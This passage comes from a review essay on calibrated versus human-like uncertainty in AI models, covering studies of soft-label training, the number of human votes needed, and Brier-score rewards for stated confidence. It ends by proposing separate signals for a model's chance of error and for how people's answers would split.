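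Devic and colleagues also object that the benchmarks cover only one source of doubt, the model's own limitations. Two patients with identical symptoms may have different illnesses, and no amount of training would remove that uncertainty. Only one benchmark deliberately included questions without a single right answer. Of the 19 methods that must be fitted to example data, researchers had tested only ten on data unlike the examples, although users' questions will often differ from them.

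They mainly recommend comparing three groups of people on a realistic task: one given a model's advice and its uncertainty, one given only the advice, and one given no advice. Sun and colleagues' second experiment came close to this, but its models were too overconfident to show whether calibrated confidence would help.

One objection to studies with people is that they are too slow and expensive for a field that produces new methods every month. Devic and colleagues reply that deploying something unhelpful costs more. They cite a sepsis-detection tool that performed so poorly in hospitals that staff tried to keep it out of their decisions. A better answer is another of their proposals, which is to test whether ECE predicts how well people decide, much as others have tested the automatic scores used in translation and summarisation. Only some of those scores matched human judgement. If ECE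 proved a good predictor, developers could keep using it without a new study for every method.

The paper's case against calibration itself is less reliable. The paper describes the 2023 theorem as proof that calibrated models are "always" suboptimal when combined with human predictions, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved only that they can be. It cites Vodrahalli and colleagues' result as a sign that calibrated probabilities may be the wrong goal, but omits the condition that the advice was better than the recipients' own judgments. Its survey shows that researchers have rarely checked whether calibration helps users of language models, so it may.

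### From card games to conversations

The experiments in this section all had two possible outcomes, advice given as a number or a mark on a scale, and people who had already committed to an opinion. Conversations with a chatbot seldom have any of these features, and doubt expressed in words is also harder to interpret.

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports the closest test with a language model. 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. They saw the model's answer with a confidence score from either a calibrated or an uncalibrated method, and used the relative size of the scores to decide when to follow the model. The study was preliminary and didn't isolate the effect of calibration. If people attend mostly to which scores are higher, discrimination (how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones)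 will matter more to them than whether answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time.

The theorem matters only for users who already have an opinion. If everyone who asks a question is equally ignorant, there is only one level of human confidence, and joint monotonicity requires only that answers with higher confidence be right at least as often as those with lower confidence. A calibrated model meets that requirement. Ordinary calibration is therefore enough for someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of a country they know nothing about. A doctor checking a diagnosis or a programmer with a theory about a bug already has an opinion, so their position is much more like the card player's.

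Multicalibration would be awkward in a chat because few people would want to state a percentage before every question. But users often reveal roughly how sure they are. Someone who writes "I'm fairly certain this is a memory leak, but can you check?" sounds more confident than someone who writes "What's wrong with this code?" Developers could sort past conversations by how sure the user sounded and test whether the model's confidence was calibrated within each group. This would show, for instance, whether a model that is calibrated on average is overconfident when it agrees with users who sound certain.

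Long answers are harder to fit into the theory. A reply about a medical condition may make ten claims, some much more likely to be true than others, and the user may act on only one of them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think their analysis could extend to more than two outcomes, but expect sequences of decisions, where each depends on the last, to be much more difficult.

A chatbot can also reduce its uncertainty by asking questions. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models that act as agents, argues that a single uncertainty score suits classification but fits poorly with conversations, where users often leave out information the model needs. If someone asks how much of a painkiller is safe and doesn't mention that it is for a child, asking who will take it is much more useful than giving a perfectly calibrated "60% sure".

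## Can one model have both properties?

A single confidence value can be both calibrated and human-like only if the model makes its mistakes on the questions people are unsure about. A model can avoid this limit by giving two values, one for its own chance of being wrong and one for how people's answers would split. Researchers have methods for training each value, but they have seldom checked how a method affects both properties.

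### Training on people's votes

Developers usually train a classifier on one label per item, such as the majority's answer. They can instead use the shares of people who chose each answer, which researchers call soft labels. For vote shares p and model probabilities q, training then minimizes the loss

H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q

Suppose people split 60/30/10 over three answers. A majority label turns this into 100/0/0, which changes which model has the lower loss:

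| Model's probabilities | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 bits | 2.68 bits |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.74 bits | 1.30 bits |

The nearly certain model scores better than the one that matches people against the majority label, but worse against the vote shares. No model can score below 1.30 bits against the vote shares, the entropy of the votes. The excess over this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which researchers use to measure a model's distance from people's votes. Singh and colleagues mistakenly claim that swapping p and q would make the divergence lowest at 100/0/0 for this vote, though their experiments don't depend on this claim. Both versions reach zero only when q equals p.

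The best-known early example is CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 photographs with more than 500,000 human judgments. Peterson and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on these judgments, which came from about 51 people per photograph. This training improved robustness and calibration, as Kohli reports in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026).

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on ChaosNLI, on politeness ratings and on a selection of CIFAR-10H photographs, many of them ambiguous. With vote shares, the correlation between the model's entropy and people's rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points on ChaosNLI and hardly changed elsewhere. Singh and colleagues also report that KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but in their detailed results the average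 fall is about 20%, and only the photographs show a fall of 32%.

Those measures cover human-likeness but not calibration. Kohli measured both after training DeBERTa, a small language model, on 2,179 ChaosNLI items and testing it on 467 others. The comparison included label smoothing, a substitute for soft labels that needs no extra annotation. It takes a fixed amount of probability from the majority's answer and spreads it evenly over all the options.

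| Training labels | ECE against the majority's answer | KL divergence from people's votes | Correlation with people's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's answer | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Majority's answer, smoothed | 0.077 | 0.175 | 0.48 |
| Vote shares | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.64 |

Only training on real votes helped the model tell contested items from clear ones. Smoothing brought the model closer to people's votes on average, but it adds the same doubt to every item. The model trained on votes had also learned more than the habits of particular annotators. When Kohli trained it on 80 people's votes and compared it with the other 20 people's, the correlation was 0.58, against 0.43 for training on the majority's answer.

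The vote shares seem to have made calibration worse as measured by this expected calibration error (ECE), which uses the majority's answer as the answer key. A model that learns to match people should do worse on this measure, because even the oracle in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, which matches people perfectly, looks badly calibrated by it. Kohli also compared the probability of each option with the average share of people who chose it, again in bins, and this error fell from 0.090 to 0.031. So the vote shares harmed calibration if 0.62 means the chance that an answer is the majority's, but improved it if 0.62 means the chance that a randomly chosen person would give that answer.

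A model can also improve by both standards at once. Inoshita and Ueno found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of their own emotion classifier but moved it further from annotators' votes. Scaling improved both measures for a simpler method, an average of five classifiers, because it sharpened probabilities that had been too evenly spread by either standard. ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.078, and the distance from annotators' votes fell from 0.527 to 0.470. After scaling, the simpler method did better than all three others on both measures.

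### Is it the uncertainty or the corrected labels?

Collecting more votes per item also corrects wrong labels, so a model could improve without learning anything from people's uncertainty. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the two effects. It used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and artificial images that blend two digits. The blended images' original soft labels came from a model. About six people per image, 480 in total, marked each of the ten digits "yes", "no" or "unsure". The new votes changed the most popular label on about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the blended ones.

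The researchers then trained small image classifiers on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new vote shares. For the most capable of the three classifiers, accuracy against the new majority labels changed as follows:

| Test images | Gain from corrected majority labels | Further gain from vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, people unanimous | −0.4 points | +1.6 points |
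| Handwritten, people divided | −0.2 points | +2.9 points |
| Blended, people unanimous | +14.8 points | +4.0 points |
| Blended, people divided | +4.4 points | +4.4 points |

On the blended images where people agreed, most of the 18.8-point gain came from corrected labels. Without this control, all of it would have seemed to come from human uncertainty. The vote shares still helped in every row, but many of the gains on handwritten digits were small compared with the variation between training runs.

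Vote shares mattered more for how close the models' probabilities were to people's. On the blended images where people were divided, the KL divergence was 1.61 after training on the model-made soft labels, 0.91 with the new majority labels and 0.48 with the human vote shares. The drop from 0.91 to 0.48 best measures what human uncertainty contributes, because the majority labels and vote shares have the same most popular answer. The model-made labels often had a different one, so their higher divergence reflects both wrong answers and uncertainty that differed from people's.

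The lower divergence indicates greater human-likeness, although Pavlovic and colleagues describe it as better calibration. They also found that a classifier's confidence on blended images fell as more annotators were unsure, with a correlation of −0.72 after training on vote shares, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with model-generated labels. These correlations come from the last stages of training and were apparently measured on the training images, so memorization may explain some of the match with annotators. The divergence is stronger evidence because they measured it on new images. All of these results come from small models and one way of generating labels, so a better generator might do much better.

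### How many votes are enough?

The number of votes needed depends on what the model should learn. Kohli repeated the ChaosNLI training with random samples of each item's 100 votes and calculated how much of the full improvement remained:

| Votes per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

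KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the less popular answers, which a small sample often misses; three votes can't show that 10% of people would choose something else.

Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that about six annotations per image are enough, but they judged this mainly by KL divergence and didn't try other numbers. On Kohli's figures, a developer who wants a model to be uncertain about the same questions as people should collect about 20 annotations. Even 20 may be slightly too few, because Kohli always used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training.

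### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and stated confidence has no effect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q along with each answer and changed the reward to

R = z − (q − z)²

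where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The average is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. For any chance p, the average reward works out as

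p² − (q − p)²

so the best confidence is q = p, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule would work here. With the logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier penalty (−ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one), an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The model would therefore score better by deliberately answering hard questions wrong.

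*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from users' tolerance for risk. It assumes that users differ in how much risk of a wrong answer they accept, with every level equally common, and averages the reward over all levels. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score directly to the tokens that express confidence, and proves that the model's best strategy is to put all the probability on the token closest to its true chance of being right.

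Damani and colleagues used their method, RLCR, to train a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the ECE improved less, from 0.46 to 0.21.

More recent work has reduced the error on unfamiliar questions a little further. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also have the model state its confidence in its reasoning. They penalize any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when it is wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on maths problems and tested it on six sets of other questions:

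| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Correctness only | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Part of RL-ARC's advantage may come from a general push towards lower confidence. If both of its extra penalties have the same weight λ, the confidence that earns the highest average reward is no longer p but

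p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

With a weight of 1, the model would maximize its expected reward by stating 58% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. This makes the reward slightly improper, but the lower confidence could help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident. AUROC rose only slightly, which fits this explanation, since lowering confidence everywhere improves calibration without better separating right answers from wrong ones.

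Neither Damani and colleagues nor Lee and Lee compared the trained models' confidence with people's. Their rewards push a model's confidence towards its own chance of success, so its confidence should be human-like only to the extent that the model and people fail on the same questions. The closest evidence is indirect. Ni and colleagues found that models trained on checkable answers were worse at predicting contested votes, but those models were not rewarded for calibration. A direct test could compare a model's confidence with people's before and after RLCR training, using the general-knowledge questions with which Moore and colleagues showed that instruction tuning harms both properties.

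*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers at once. In one example, the model is given a patient's symptoms and assigns a confidence of 0.4 to tuberculosis and 0.3 each to pneumonia and bronchitis. Training scores each number against the correct diagnoses, not against the share of doctors who would choose that diagnosis, although the numbers look like vote shares. The model's lists contained more correct diagnoses on average than three separate answers sampled from a model trained with ordinary RLCR (0.77 against 0.65), but the first diagnosis was right less often (43% against 55%).

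### Keeping the signals apart

Baan and colleagues recommend using a model's probabilities to represent variation among people and a separate module to estimate the chance of error. The module could learn from the model's past mistakes, using the model's token probabilities and features of the question.

The same scoring rule can train both signals, and the developer only has to change what z records. If z records whether an answer matches the answer key, the best q is the chance that the answer is right. If z records whether one randomly chosen person gave that answer, the best q is the share of people who would give it.

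Another option is to split one model's uncertainty into two parts, as Inoshita and Ueno did with a collection of classifiers trained on the same data. They treated the average entropy of the individual classifiers as ambiguity in the question, and any additional entropy in the combined prediction as the model's ignorance. Suppose the combined prediction is 50/50 between yes and no. If every classifier predicts 50/50, all of the entropy counts as ambiguity. If half the classifiers give yes a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0, all of the entropy counts as ignorance.

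In practice, the split separated ambiguity from ignorance less well. The ambiguity part had a correlation of 0.49 with how often annotators disagreed about each emotion, but only 0.34 on the final test data, and both figures are based on fewer than 25 emotions. The ignorance part should have predicted errors better, but its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.70 for the two parts together. This may be because a classifier often misses the majority's answer on comments that divide people, so ambiguity also predicts errors. Separate training therefore looks safer than splitting one number.

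A third step has to express the chance of error. It can choose a phrase from a list of how people interpret each one, or it can print a percentage, which Ulmer and colleagues report that people tend to prefer to receive. People rate "almost certain" at 92% on average, so for an answer with a 99% chance of being right, the percentage would be clearer. This step doesn't change which answers the model is uncertain about.

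Suppose the model is almost always right about capitals, and 60% of people think that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The system might handle that question and a contested one like this:

| | What is the capital of Australia? | Is it rude to recline your seat on a plane? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 1% | None, because there is no answer key |
| How people would divide | 60% Sydney, 40% Canberra | 50% yes, 50% no |
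| What the user reads | "Canberra. I'm 99% sure, although many people think it's Sydney." | "There's no agreed answer. About half of people would say yes." |

A model with only calibrated confidence would give the user the right capital but no warning that others may dispute it, while a model with only human-like uncertainty would lean towards Sydney. On the question about seats, an answer of only "50%" could mean either that people disagree or that the model lacks the information to answer.

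The system still needs to give a chance of error for contested questions, because its estimate of how people split could be wrong. If it has seen few votes on similar questions, it should say it is unsure of the split. It also has to recognize which questions are contested. If it treated the capital of Australia as a matter of opinion, it would present Sydney, a common mistake, as a reasonable view.

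### Could a probe supply the second signal?

A probe could estimate how much people would disagree while leaving the model's answers and calibrated confidence unchanged. The probes fitted to the general-knowledge questions estimated disagreement better than the models' own probabilities did. A probe may only be detecting the topic, but that matters less here because the estimate has to be accurate and doesn't have to show how the model works. It would still matter on new topics, where the learned link between topic and disagreement might not hold.

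Those probes predicted only how much people disagreed, so the system would need further outputs to identify Sydney as the rival answer. Developers would also have to refit the probe whenever training changed the model's activations, and fitting it requires human votes, as soft-label training does. A small separate model trained on the same votes might do just as well, since the small model Ni and colleagues trained usually beat much larger language models.

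### The costs of two signals

The main difficulty is collecting the data. Twenty votes on each of Kohli's 2,179 training items come to about 43,600 votes, for one narrow task with three possible answers. A chatbot would need votes on many kinds of question, from people who resemble its users, and the votes would become outdated as opinions changed. The calibration reward also requires correct answers, which are easy to get for maths problems but hard to get for medical advice.

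Two signals also give users more to interpret. Someone who reads that many people think Australia's capital is Sydney might take this as a reason to doubt Canberra, which would undo the benefit of stating 99% confidence. The second signal describes people in general, so it can't replace multicalibration, which depends on the particular user's confidence.

Researchers don't yet know whether people would use two signals well. In 2024, Baan and colleagues knew of no study that had tested even the simpler question of how models with different calibration scores affect users. The later card game experiment compared different versions of an AI's confidence, but each participant saw only one number. A useful experiment would include both factual and contested questions, and show some people only the chance of error, some only the expected split, and some both. The researchers could then check whether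 people who saw both relied on correct factual answers more often, and whether they still recognized which questions had no agreed answer.
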